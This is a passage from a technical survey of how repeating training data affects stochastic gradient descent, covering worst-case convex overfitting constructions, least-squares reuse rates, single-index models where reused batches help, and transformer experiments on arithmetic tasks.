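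Sampling with replacement only delays the problem. The same lower bound holds with probability at least 1/4 from about 2n log n steps, or 184,000 steps for 10,000 examples. By then SGD has usually seen every training example. This does not contradict the positive result of Koren and colleagues, which covers only the first n steps.

### How the first pass stores the training set

The loss in this construction has two parts. One is a version of Feldman's function, for which some bad vector u is missing from every training example. By itself it is harmless, because it is flat around w = 0 and SGD never leaves the starting point. The other part has kinks, and in its simplest form it is

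h(w) = max{0, −w(1), …, −w(d)}.

At w = 0, the subgradients of h include the zero vector and every vector with −1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. A step with the zero vector leaves the model unchanged, while a step with any of the others raises one coordinate by η.

Suppose first that the choice of subgradient may depend on all examples used so far. During the first epoch the subgradient is always zero, so the model stays at w = 0, which is optimal. By the end of the epoch SGD has used every training example, which determines which vector u is missing from all of them. In this version, the vectors in Feldman's set consist of zeros and ones. During the second epoch, the subgradients raise the coordinates in which u has a one, moving the model to ηu. Feldman's function stays flat for every training example because none contains u, so no gradient reverses the movement. A new example contains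 u with probability 1/2 and then has a higher loss. Since u has order n ones, the model ends up at a distance of order η√n from the optimum.

The same scheme would fail during the first epoch. A vector missing from the examples so far can still appear in the next example, and that example's gradient would then push the model back.

Real subgradients depend only on the current model and the current example, so the model itself has to contain a record of the earlier examples. The construction uses a method that Livni developed for GD, which adds a single parameter x. Every possible example z receives a code number α(z), and the loss gains a small term (γ/2)·(x² − 2α(z)x). A gradient step then replaces x with

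(1 − γη)·x + γη·α(z).

To see how this stores information, suppose that γη is 0.9 and that the codes are the digits 1 to 9, each divided by 9. Each step shifts the decimal digits of x one place to the right and puts the new example's digit immediately after the decimal point. Starting from x = 0, examples with the digits 3, 7 and 4 produce 0.3, then 0.73, then 0.473. In the actual construction, γ is tiny, so the extra term hardly changes the loss. With suitable codes, x still has a different value for every possible sequence of examples.

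At each value of x, the loss can therefore have the slope that the sample-dependent choice would have produced. Livni proved that some convex, Lipschitz function has all the required slopes. This function is differentiable at the points SGD visits, so the result does not depend on which subgradient a program picks at a kink.

### When rapid overfitting is possible

These theorems are about the worst case. The loss depends on the step size and the number of steps, so each setting has its own bad problem, and nothing suggests that ordinary training losses resemble any of them. The coding method also assumes exact arithmetic. To distinguish all sequences of 10,000 examples, x needs at least 10,000 bits, whereas computers usually store a parameter in 64 bits or fewer. (Koren and colleagues spread their record over many additional coordinates instead.)

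The number of parameters also has to be at least of order n. When there are many more examples than parameters, a model that nearly minimises the empirical loss also has a low excess risk, by the theorem of Carmon and colleagues. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether their result has a counterpart in settings where uniform convergence holds regardless of dimension, such as linear predictors with bounded weights.

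Smoothness rules out a sudden failure in the second epoch. With gradients of length at most 1 and a step size of 0.01, Hardt and colleagues' stability bound limits the expected generalisation gap to 0.04 after two epochs. Smaller steps allow much longer runs under the same bound. Lei and colleagues' guarantee for momentum also covers Nesterov's version. It improves from 1/√n to √(F(w*)/n) when some model w* has a low population loss F(w*), provided that F(w*) is at least 1/n.

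Nobody has determined the worst-case excess risk of multi-pass SGD for smooth losses on a bounded domain. The question is open once ηK, the step size times the number of epochs, reaches order 1, for example after about 100 epochs at a step size of 0.01. Feldman's smooth construction proves that bad minimisers exist for such losses, but not that SGD reaches them.

Even for losses with kinks, the bounds of Vansover-Hager and colleagues apply only from the end of the second epoch. The model still has the one-pass guarantee when that epoch begins. It is unknown how quickly the worst-case error grows in between, because neither the one-pass proof nor the stability bounds help there. In the construction for small numbers of epochs, SGD reaches the bad model within the first half of the second epoch.

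### Held-out data as a safeguard

A developer can avoid most of this risk by holding out some of the data. Kale and colleagues analysed a procedure that resembles common practice:

1. Split the n examples into two halves.
2. Run k epochs of SGD on the first half, with a step size of 1/√(nj) in epoch j, and after each epoch save the average of all models so far.
3. Return the saved model with the lowest loss on the second half.

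They proved that its expected population loss exceeds that of one pass over n/2 examples by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This holds because the model from the first epoch is one of the candidates, and no candidate was trained on the second half of the data. If later epochs overfit badly, the procedure will usually select an earlier model. For example, with 100 saved models, 5,000 held-out examples and losses between 0 and 1, every model's held-out loss is within 0.029 of its population loss with 95% confidence, by the finite-class bound. The selected model's population loss is then at most 0.058 higher than the lowest among the 100.

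Held-out selection leaves only half of the data for training, which makes the one-pass bound larger by a factor of √2, but the procedure can benefit from later epochs when they help. Kale and colleagues constructed a problem on which one pass cannot do better than order 1/√n, while k epochs with held-out selection reach order 1/√(nk). Part of the loss in that problem is the same for every example and takes many steps to minimise, so additional epochs reduce it without new data. Reuse can also help on much more familiar problems such as least squares, for which *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that SGD with suitable step sizes reaches the best possible statistical rate after many epochs.

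## Least squares: how long repeated data stays as good as new

For least squares (fitting a linear model with squared error), researchers can often calculate the population loss after many epochs, whereas for general convex losses they mostly have only worst-case bounds. The calculations show that repeated examples can be nearly as useful as new ones for a while, with the duration depending on the inputs, the label noise and the step sizes.

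### Bias and variance

Suppose the label of an input vector x is ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ, where the noise ξ is independent of x and has mean zero and variance σ². With half the squared error as the loss, a step of SGD changes the model's error w − w* to

wₜ − w* = (I − ηxxᵀ)(wₜ₋₁ − w*) + ηξx,

where I is the identity matrix, and x and ξ belong to the example at step t. This rule is linear, so the error splits into two parts that evolve separately. The bias starts at w₀ − w* and evolves as if the labels had no noise. The variance part starts at zero and collects the effects of the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the expected excess risk is the sum of a bias term and a variance term, even when examples recur.

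The size of each term depends on the matrix H = E[xxᵀ]. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, called the spectrum, measure how much the inputs vary along d perpendicular directions. A step on fresh data multiplies the expected bias along direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, so removing most of it takes about 1/(ηλᵢ) steps. SGD diverges if η is too large, so directions with small eigenvalues always take many steps, which can reuse old examples.

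Repeating examples, by contrast, does not reduce variance, because a repeated example has the same label noise each time. With N distinct examples, this noise leaves a squared error of about σ²/(Nλᵢ) in the fitted coefficient of direction i. The excess risk weights this error by λᵢ/2, so each direction that SGD has learned adds about σ²/(2N) to the excess risk, whatever its eigenvalue. Only more distinct examples can lower this amount.

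Theorists often assume that both the spectrum and the target follow power laws. Let λᵢ = i^(−a), and let direction i contribute i^(−b) to the excess risk of the model w = 0, with a and b above 1. After L steps, SGD has learned roughly the first k = L^(1/a) directions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bias term is then k^(1−b), and the variance term is k/N when σ² = 1. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, this gives:

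| Epochs | Directions learned | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

The two terms are equal when k = N^(1/b), which takes N^(a/b) steps, or N^(a/b − 1) epochs. Up to that point, repeated examples reduce the error at the same rate as new ones would.

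### When one pass is not enough

*Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) showed that multiple passes can be statistically better than one. Its "hard" problems are those with a > b in the notation above. A typical case is fitting a rough function with much smoother features, where the function's fine detail lies in directions with tiny eigenvalues. For one pass, the best known guarantee on these problems is an excess risk of order N^(−(b−1)/a). With about N^(a/b − 1) passes, the average of the SGD models has excess risk of order N^(−(b−1)/b). When b is at least 2 and the features satisfy a further condition, no method can guarantee a better rate.

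The best number of passes therefore grows with the dataset. With more examples, learning each direction adds less variance, so it is worth learning more of them. On hard problems, the number of steps needed to do so grows faster than the number of examples.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with b = 2 and between 100 and 1,000 examples, averaging over 100 repetitions. For a = 1.5 and a = 2, the best number of steps grew in proportion to N, so a fixed number of passes was enough. It grew roughly as N^1.25 for a = 2.5 and N^1.5 for a = 3, as predicted. Shuffling the data or keeping it in a fixed order gave the same scaling as sampling with replacement, the only scheme their theorem covers.

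They also fitted a linear model to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and found that the best number of passes increased with the number of images. This is weaker evidence, because their estimates correspond to a = 1.7 and b = 1.61, which is only just on the hard side. With these values, the theorem predicts that the number of passes grows no faster than about N^0.05.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, added the size of the model. Their model has M parameters, which multiply M random combinations of the original features. They assumed normally distributed inputs, sampling with replacement and a step size that is halved at regular intervals. For a ≥ b and up to about N^(a/b) steps, they proved that the excess risk is of order

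M^(1−b) + L^((1−b)/a),

up to logarithmic factors. One pass over L fresh examples gives the same expression. A large enough model therefore improves from N^((1−b)/a) after one pass to N^((1−b)/b) after N^(a/b − 1) passes. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent changes from −0.25 to −0.33. With a million examples, 100 passes are worth as much as one pass over 100 million, ignoring constants.

Lin and colleagues approximately confirmed these exponents in simulations with 1,000 parameters. Once N was much larger than M^b, about 32,000 in these simulations, the first term dominated and repetition no longer improved the scaling. Repetition also does not improve the rate when b lies between a and a + 1. The target then depends mostly on directions with large eigenvalues, and one pass with a well-chosen step size already achieves N^((1−b)/b).

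Variance can come from the random choice of features as well as from label noise. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) studies a similar model with as many random features as training examples. Even with noise-free labels, this variance eventually makes the model's expected test loss grow like the square root of the training time, though only after about N^a steps. Averaging the predictions of several models with independently chosen features reduces this growth in proportion to the number of models.

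### What random sampling adds

The one-pass proof fails when SGD reuses an example. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also used step sizes too large for a stability argument, so they instead compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent (GD) on the same data. *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison exact for models with enough parameters to fit every training label.

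Suppose SGD samples with replacement. Since the gradient is linear in w, the average SGD model over all possible random picks is exactly the GD model after the same number of steps with the same step size. The excess risk is quadratic, so its average equals its value at the average model plus a term for the spread around it:

expected excess risk of SGD = excess risk of GD + fluctuation error.

The fluctuation error is never negative, so for the same step size and number of steps, GD does at least as well as SGD on average. On the convex problems of the previous section, by contrast, GD overfits where one-pass SGD succeeds.

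SGD can still take less computation than GD. Zou and colleagues compared how many single-example gradients each method uses to reach the same rate when λᵢ = i^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, and the target has equal expected weight in every direction. Their bounds give about N² for GD and N^1.5 for SGD, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, ignoring those factors, that is about 100 million gradients for GD and one million for SGD.

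For SGD this amounts to 100 epochs. One pass would be enough according to the formula of Lin and colleagues, because a = b here. The results differ because Zou and colleagues use a constant step size and return the last model, so the step size has to be very small to suppress the fluctuations. Decaying the step size or averaging the models would also suppress them.

Very long training can also be harmless. For certain spectra, the excess risk of a model that fits all its noisy labels exactly still goes to zero as the dataset grows, which is called benign overfitting. The bound of Zou and colleagues covers SGD in this case, even after infinitely many steps.

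### The effective reuse rate

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* expresses the value of repetition as a single number. Let R(K, N) be the expected excess risk after K epochs over N examples, reshuffled for each epoch, with the best constant step size for that K and N. The effective reuse rate is

E(K, N) = (1/N) · min{N′ : R(1, N′) ≤ R(K, N)}.

If three epochs over a million examples match one pass over 2.5 million, for instance, E is 2.5.

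The main theorem assumes bounded inputs, a fixed number of parameters d and a positive smallest eigenvalue λ_d, which makes the population loss strongly convex. The number of epochs may grow no faster than N^0.1. As N goes to infinity,

- E(K, N) ≈ K when K is far below log N, and
- E(K, N) ≈ tr(H) · log N/(4λ_d·d) when K is far above log N.

The logarithm is natural. Since tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues, the ceiling is (log N)/4 times the ratio of the average eigenvalue to the smallest.

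The proof approximates the excess risk for many epochs by three terms:

(c/2) · λ_d · exp(−2λ_d·ηKN) + ησ²·tr(H)/4 + σ²d/(2N).

The first is the remaining bias in the flattest direction, where c is the squared starting error. The second is the noise that a constant step size leaves in the final model. The third is the excess risk of the empirical minimiser, which no number of epochs can remove. The best step size is about log(KN)/(2λ_d·KN), which makes the second term

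σ² · tr(H) · log(KN)/(8λ_d·KN).

When K is far below log N, this term dominates. The risk then depends only on the product KN, so K epochs over N examples are as good as one pass over KN fresh examples. When K is far above log N, the third term dominates, and setting it equal to the one-pass risk on N′ fresh examples gives the ceiling on how many fresh examples the repeated data can be worth.

The third term is negligible at first because the influence of each example fades before SGD uses it again. Suppose H is the identity matrix and the dataset has a million examples. In a two-epoch run with the best step size, an example's contribution to the model shrinks to about 3% of its original size over one epoch, so its label noise acts almost like fresh noise when it returns. In a 14-epoch run, the step size is smaller, and about 56% of the contribution remains after one epoch.

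For the identity matrix, the ceiling is (log N)/4, or about 3.5 for a million examples and 5.2 for a billion. If the average eigenvalue were ten times the smallest, the ceilings would be 35 and 52. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula is asymptotic. Its derivation replaces log N′ with log N, for example, and keeping log N′ would raise 3.5 to 3.8. The theorem also requires K to be far above log N but no larger than order N^0.1. If the constant in that upper bound is 1, N^0.1 does not exceed log N until N reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵.

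### Why the step-size schedule matters

The factor log N comes from the one-pass run used for comparison. With a constant step size, the final model depends mainly on the last part of the data, so one pass does not use all its examples efficiently. According to the formula, the one-pass run's excess risk is about 3.5 times that of the empirical minimiser when H is the identity and N is a million. Repeating the data can reduce the excess risk by at most this factor.

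*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* acknowledges this and gives a preliminary analysis of decaying step sizes. If the step sizes eventually shrink like 1/t, one pass comes within a factor of order κ of the best possible risk, σ²d/(2N), where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Infinitely many epochs reach this risk to leading order. The ceiling on E(K, N) is then of order κ and no longer grows with the dataset. How quickly E(K, N) approaches this ceiling is an open problem.

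A better one-pass method would leave even less to gain from further passes. If the dataset is large enough, the streaming algorithm of Frostig and colleagues nearly matches the empirical minimiser after a single pass, so the ceiling measured against it would be close to 1.

### A power-law ceiling for rare features

The ceiling can be much higher when many features are rare. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* also analyses a model with noiseless labels in which each example contains only one feature. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(−s) for some s > 1, a Zipf distribution like that of words in a text. The feature's squared size is i^(−q), with q > 0.

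A dataset of N examples typically contains the features up to about rank N^(1/s), and the model cannot learn the others from repeated data. But after T steps, SGD has learned only the features up to about rank T^(1/(s+q)), because it learns small features slowly. Further epochs help until T^(1/(s+q)) reaches N^(1/s), which takes about N^(q/s) epochs. So E(K, N) is close to K when K is far below N^(q/s), and levels off at order N^(q/s) when K is far above it.

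In a simulation with s = 3.5 and q = 1, the fitted exponent was 0.279, close to the predicted 2/7 (about 0.286). Ignoring constants, N^(2/7) is about 52 for a million examples and 370 for a billion.

This ceiling depends both on the spectrum and on whether a direction has a small eigenvalue because its feature is small or because its feature is rare. Repetition helps with small features, but rare ones may be missing from the dataset altogether. If the squared size of the features falls only like a power of log i, and their probabilities compensate so that H keeps the same power-law spectrum, the ceiling grows only like that power of log N.

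### Tests on language models

The same paper measured E(K, N) for a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters. The training sets had 0.2 to 2 billion tokens of web text, and each run lasted 100 epochs at a constant learning rate (step size). A run on 200 billion fresh tokens provided the one-pass losses for comparison.

For up to about five epochs, E(K, N) grew nearly in step with K. The paper defines the saturation point as the number of epochs at which E(K, N) falls below 0.75K. Over five dataset sizes, it followed

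saturation point ≈ 0.80 · log N + 5.21,

with N in billions of tokens and a correlation of 0.97. Larger datasets therefore tolerated more repetition, but a tenfold increase in size added fewer than two epochs. Fitted laws for repeated tokens had earlier assumed that the benefit depends only on the number of epochs.

Further runs added a final epoch in which the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its value. The fit became 2.35 · log N + 5.25, about three times as steep in log N as before. The linear theory with decaying step sizes would instead suggest a ceiling that does not grow with N. However, the second fit uses only four dataset sizes, and both fits cover only a tenfold range of N, which is too narrow to distinguish a logarithm from a small power of N. All the runs used the same model size.

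The learning-rate schedule also affects when repetition starts to do harm. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares schedules for language models trained on repeated high-quality text. A constant learning rate allowed the most repetitions before the validation loss rose, and the earlier the decay began, the sooner the loss rose. This may be because a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low.

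Repeating data may start to do harm well after its benefit has weakened. Yang and colleagues found that small language models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens reached their lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs.

### Why the convex lower bounds do not apply

In the worst-case problems of Vansover-Hager and colleagues, a second pass over the data can raise the excess risk to a constant. Least squares is also convex, but the loss, the spectrum and the choice of step size are different.

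In least squares, every gradient is a multiple of the current input. A model that starts at zero therefore remains a linear combination of training inputs, and SGD cannot move it in a direction perpendicular to all of them. The worst-case construction relies on such movement, which the kinks in its loss produce. Squared error has no kinks, and its gradient pulls the model back toward the minimum along any direction that the data cover.

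The lower bound also uses a different problem for each dataset size, and each problem has more than 500 parameters per example. The theorem for strongly convex least squares, by contrast, keeps the distribution and the number of parameters fixed while N grows. Lin and colleagues allow infinitely many input features, but the eigenvalues shrink so quickly that only about N^(1/b) directions matter at the best stopping time.

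E(K, N) compares runs that each use their own best step size, which is roughly K times smaller for K epochs than for one. The failure after two epochs occurs when SGD keeps the step size that is best for one epoch. Tuning doesn't fully explain these results, though. Even with the best step size for two epochs, the worst-case excess risk is of order N^(−1/4), compared with N^(−1/2) after one pass. And on hard least-squares problems, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues get their improvement with the same constant step size however many passes they make.

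Least squares can still overfit, but it does so gradually. In the case with a million examples, the estimated excess risk rises back to its one-pass level only after about 700 epochs.

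## When repeated examples teach more than fresh ones

For least squares, a repeated example is at best as useful as a new one, but on some non-convex problems it can be more useful. A small network that takes two gradient steps on the same batch can learn a pattern that it does not learn when the second step uses fresh examples. Theorists have proved this for artificial data, and experiments with transformers on arithmetic show a similar benefit, though probably for a different reason.

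### Searching for one hidden direction

The usual test problem is the single-index model. An input x is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends only on the component of x along a hidden direction θ, a vector of length 1:

y = g(z), where z = ⟨x, θ⟩.

Here z is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1, whereas in earlier sections it was a whole example. Each neuron of a small network computes σ(⟨w, x⟩), where w is the neuron's weight vector and σ is a fixed non-linear function called the activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The hard part of learning is turning w towards θ. If w has length 1, its overlap m = ⟨w, θ⟩ is 1 when the two directions agree, but only about 1/√d in size when w is random.

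How hard the search is depends on g. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on are uncorrelated when z is normal, and any reasonable g is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent ℓ is the order of the first polynomial in this sum with a non-zero weight. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that ℓ determines how many fresh examples one-pass SGD needs. The table omits constants, and the upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors.

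| ℓ | Example of g(z) | Fresh examples needed | For d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tanh z | d | 5,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 43,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 25 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 125 billion |

For ℓ ≥ 3, training takes on the order of d^(ℓ−1) steps. Near m = 0, the population loss falls only in proportion to m^ℓ, so its slope is of order m^(ℓ−1). With ℓ = 3 and d = 5,000, a random start has an overlap m of about 0.014 and a slope of about 0.0002. Each step also adds noise in all d directions, which reduces the overlap unless the step size is at most of order d^(−ℓ/2). At that step size, one step raises m by about d^(1/2−ℓ), so doubling the initial overlap takes about d^(ℓ−1) steps.

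Once the overlap reaches some fixed level, such as 0.1, SGD needs only on the order of d more examples to bring it close to 1. When ℓ is 2 or more, SGD therefore uses nearly all the data in the initial search.

### What the second gradient contains

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed how a second step on the same batch can shorten this search. One example is a single neuron whose output starts close to zero, trained with squared loss on the target y = z³ − 3z. The gradient on a given data point is then roughly a constant times y·σ′(h)·x, where h is the input to the activation, scaled to be of order 1, and σ′ is the activation's slope.

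1. In the first step, the weights move along θ in proportion to the average of y·σ′(h)·z. At the start, w is nearly perpendicular to θ, so h is almost independent of z and the average splits into E[σ′(h)] · E[yz]. The second factor is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the neuron gains no overlap with θ.
2. The weights have nevertheless gained a multiple of y·x for every example in the batch. When the same example returns, this changes its h by a term proportional to y·‖x‖²/d. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, the term is about c·y for some constant c that depends on the step size. The other examples in the batch add random terms of order 1/√d each. With order d examples, these add up to noise of order 1, which does not drown out the label.
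3. The second gradient on the example is therefore proportional to y·σ′(c·y + noise)·x, which contains a non-linear function of the label. Writing σ′ as a power series produces terms in y, y², y³ and so on.
4. The average of y²z is zero, because y²z changes sign when z does. But E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. With a suitable activation and step size, the second step therefore gives w an overlap with θ that does not shrink as d grows.

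If the second batch is fresh, h carries no information about the new labels, so the average in the second step is again proportional to E[yz], which is zero. Dandi and colleagues call the change in step 2 "hidden progress" because the overlap with θ is still zero when it happens.

A batch of order d examples is enough because the random part of the gradient, averaged over n examples, has length about √(d/n). When n is a fixed multiple of d, this is comparable to the length of the part along θ.

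The method fails when g is even (g(−z) = g(z)). Reflecting the inputs along θ then changes the sign of z but leaves every label the same, and the reflected inputs are just as likely as the originals. For any function F of the label, the average of F(y)·z therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. Dandi and colleagues proved that when the batch has on the order of d examples, no fixed number of steps on that same batch finds the direction of an even target as d grows.

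Simulations also compared the two regimes, with d = 5,000 and batches of n = 3d = 15,000 examples, averaged over 32 runs. For tanh z, both regimes found the direction. For z³ − 3z, reusing the batch gave a clear overlap after two steps, while fresh batches gave none, despite using 30,000 distinct examples, twice as many. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which is even, neither regime made progress. The simulations used the ReLU activation, max{0, h}, although the theorem requires an activation without kinks.

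The results extend to labels that depend on a few hidden directions. Here the "leap" of a target takes the place of the information exponent and measures how many factors a one-pass learner has to discover at once. Emmanuel Abbe and co-workers had conjectured in 2023 that reusing examples could reduce the number needed for a target with leap ℓ only to order d^(ℓ/2), or order d if that is larger. For ℓ = 3 and d = 5,000, this would be about 350,000 examples. The two-step result refutes the conjecture, since order d examples suffice for many targets whatever their leap. Some targets with several directions, such as the product of three components, z₁z₂z₃, stay hard because of other symmetries.

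### From a first overlap to a trained network

After reaching a fixed overlap with θ, the network still has to learn g. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can reach a small population loss for every polynomial g, using order d examples up to logarithmic factors. No method can succeed with fewer than order d.

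The proof covers even polynomials, which take more than a fixed number of steps. For an even target, some function of the label, such as y², has information exponent 2. The push towards θ is then proportional to the current overlap, so the overlap grows by a constant factor each round. Growing from 1/√d to a fixed level therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to log d.

The generative exponent, p, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is at most 2 for every polynomial, but can be larger for other functions. When p is at least 2, Lee and colleagues' method needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This is Ben Arous and colleagues' one-pass formula with p in place of ℓ.

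The algorithm in the proof is more artificial than ordinary training because it trains the first layer before the second and uses activations that are sums of Hermite polynomials, which differ from neuron to neuron. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on z³ − 3z. After 16,384 steps on one fixed batch, the network reached a low test error once the batch size was roughly proportional to d. When it was trained on a stream of fresh batches of eight examples instead, it gained no clear overlap even after on the order of d² examples.

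*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the second use of an example can immediately follow the first. Its algorithm draws one example, makes a trial step on it, and computes the gradient on the same example at the trial point. It then applies this gradient to the original weights and discards the example. For polynomial targets, the algorithm achieves an overlap with θ using on the order of d·log² d examples. Practical methods such as extragradient and sharpness-aware minimisation already use similar double steps.

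This algorithm never returns to earlier examples, so it could run on a stream of fresh samples. Its advantage therefore comes from taking two gradients on the same example, and training on a finite dataset is only one way to do that.

Sparse parities are among the exceptions. Their label y is the product of a few inputs that are each +1 or −1, so y is also +1 or −1. Any function of y can therefore be written as a + b·y for some numbers a and b, so transforming the label reveals nothing new.

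### The barrier belongs to squared loss

The main objection to calling this an advantage of reuse is that the one-pass barrier comes largely from squared loss. The objection uses the statistical query model, in which the algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives its population average to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. A correlational query has the form y·φ(x), where the label enters only as a multiplier.

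For a network f with parameters w, the population gradient of the squared error is

−2E[y·∇f(x)] + 2E[f(x)·∇f(x)].

The first term is a correlational query, and the second does not involve the label. For single-index targets, a correlational learner needs answers with errors below about d^(−ℓ/4), unless it makes exponentially many queries. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests that n must be at least of order d^(ℓ/2). Alex Damian and co-workers reached that number with fresh examples in 2023 by smoothing the loss, so d^(ℓ−1) was already known to be a limit of plain SGD rather than of fresh data. The second gradient on a reused example contains y·σ′(c·y + noise), so it is not a correlational query.

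Changing the loss also removes the restriction. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) point out that the absolute error |f(x) − y| has slope sign(f(x) − y), which is a non-linear function of the label. For the target y = z³ − 3z, a direct calculation gives E[sign(y)·z] ≈ −0.44. So if a network's output starts near zero, its first gradient contains information about θ, even when each example is fresh and used only once.

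Joshi and colleagues' own theorems concern labels that depend on a few of the d input coordinates. One of their examples, with inputs of +1 or −1, is

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄,

where the learner does not know which four coordinates matter. The average of y·x₁ is zero, and so is the average of y times any pair of coordinates, so a correlational learner has to test triples. This takes order d³ queries. The average of sign(y)·x₁, however, is −1/8, so single coordinates are enough and the number of queries falls to order d. For d = 1,000, that is a thousand instead of a billion, ignoring constants. Joshi and colleagues proved that for problems of this type, gradients of the absolute error are as powerful as unrestricted statistical queries. In their simulations, one-pass SGD on a two-layer network also escaped the correlational bound when they replaced the squared error with the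 absolute error. With labels of +1 or −1, the change of loss does not help, for the same reason that reuse does not help with parities.

The barrier also depends on the inputs. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that when the inputs have a random non-zero mean, order d examples suffice for every Lipschitz target, whatever its information exponent. The cubic target is not Lipschitz, but it illustrates why. If z has mean 0.5 instead of 0, the average of y·(z − 0.5) is 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, so even a correlational query is enough to find the direction.

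The theorems show that for plain SGD with squared loss and centred normal inputs, a second gradient on an old example can improve the model more than a first gradient on a new one. They do not show that fresh examples are inherently less informative, and there are other ways past the barrier besides reuse.

### What gradient training can learn in principle

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, compared the two regimes without fixing the network in advance. They supposed that a computer limits every gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. They then proved that

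- SGD on fresh batches of b examples can simulate any learning algorithm that works from samples, if ρ is below 1/(8b), and
- gradient descent on one fixed set of m examples can simulate any such algorithm that uses m samples, if ρ is below 1/(8m).

For batches of 64, the first condition requires a precision finer than 1/512. For a fixed set of 15,000 examples, the second requires a precision finer than 1/120,000, or about 17 bits. Changing one example in an average over b examples changes the average by only about 1/b, so a gradient must be precise enough to register that change if it is to reveal properties of single examples. Abbe and colleagues construct networks whose gradients can be used to evaluate a sequence of queries about such properties and so recover complete examples. Coarse rounding hides the effect of any single example on the average. Once b is much larger than log(d)/ρ²,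 SGD on fresh batches can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

Both regimes are therefore universal in principle, and precision matters more than whether the data are fresh. But the simulation allows the number of steps and the size of the network to grow polynomially, so the result does not distinguish between needing d examples and needing d². It also relies on networks designed for the simulation, whereas the single-index results concern an ordinary network trained in the usual way.

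Statistical-query bounds can also overestimate how many examples gradient training needs, because they allow for worst-case errors in the answers to queries, whereas random sampling errors have a more favourable structure. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes a problem with normally distributed data for which a statistical-query bound suggests order d² examples, although gradient methods need only order d.

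### Repeated examples on arithmetic tasks

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested the effect of repeating training examples on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They varied the number of distinct examples but kept the total number processed the same. The models had 22 to 35 million parameters. A program generated the problems, so the supply of fresh examples was practically unlimited.

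In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1 million. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model predicts correctly. In another task, it had to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after division by 67, where always guessing 0 is right about 3% of the time. The table gives average scores after the model had processed about a billion examples in the divisor task and 600 million in the multiplication task.

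| Distinct examples | Divisors correct | Multiplication accuracy | Multiplication runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The best results came from repeating each example about 20 to 40 times for divisors and 12 to 24 times for multiplication. Very small sets led to overfitting. The multiplication result is unlikely to be luck. If models trained on fresh data had the same 28% success rate as those trained on a repeated set of 50 million examples, the probability of 30 failures in a row would be about 1 in 20,000. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none with unlimited data did.

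A third task was to compute the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices with a four-layer transformer, where earlier work had needed eight layers. After training on up to 500 million examples, counting repeats, 4 of 30 models trained on repeated data reached 99% accuracy, compared with 0 of 5 trained on fresh data. Three of the four used 50 million examples ten times each, and the other used 10 million examples 50 times each. This comparison is weak on its own, because five runs with a 4 in 30 chance of success would all fail about half the time.

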